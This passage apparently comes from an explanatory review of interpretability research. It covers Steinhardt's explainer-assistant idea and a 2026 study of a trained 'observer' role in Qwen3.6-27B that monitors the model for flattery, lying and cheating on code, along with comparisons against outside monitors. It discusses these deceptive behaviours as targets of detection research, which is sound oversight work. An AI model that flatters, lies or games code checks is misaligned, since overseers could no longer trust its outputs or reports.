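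Steinhardt expects the assistant to gain a complete understanding of the network if it is large enough and has enough data, but that depends on the task it learns. An assistant that learns only to predict ordinary text can rely on correlations, as the dog detector did when it used an activation that later layers ignored. Steinhardt also suggests more demanding tasks, such as predicting the results of interventions or finding neurons that switch a behaviour off. Even if the assistant succeeds, people will understand only what passes through the bottleneck, and a list of concepts leaves out how the concepts interact. Steinhardt suggests replacing the list with something more structured, such as logical formulas.

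Training on measured behaviour has since produced better results. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an "observer", an extra role within Qwen3.6-27B that answers questions about the model's normal assistant role. Part of its training used counterfactual questions made with the CHIVE method. On tests for problems such as flattery, lying and cheating on code, the observer had an average AUROC of 0.907, against 0.828 for an outside model reading the transcript and 0.796 for an activation oracle. But the observer and the outside model did about equally well when both could reason before answering.

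The observer shares the assistant's weights, so it may have information that outsiders lack. Two other models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But they also did worse than the outside model without that training, so they may just have been poor monitors. When Karvonen and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict the effects of prompt edits, neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The observer can warn people about a behaviour, but its answers do not describe the steps that produced it, so they are not a mechanistic account by either standard.
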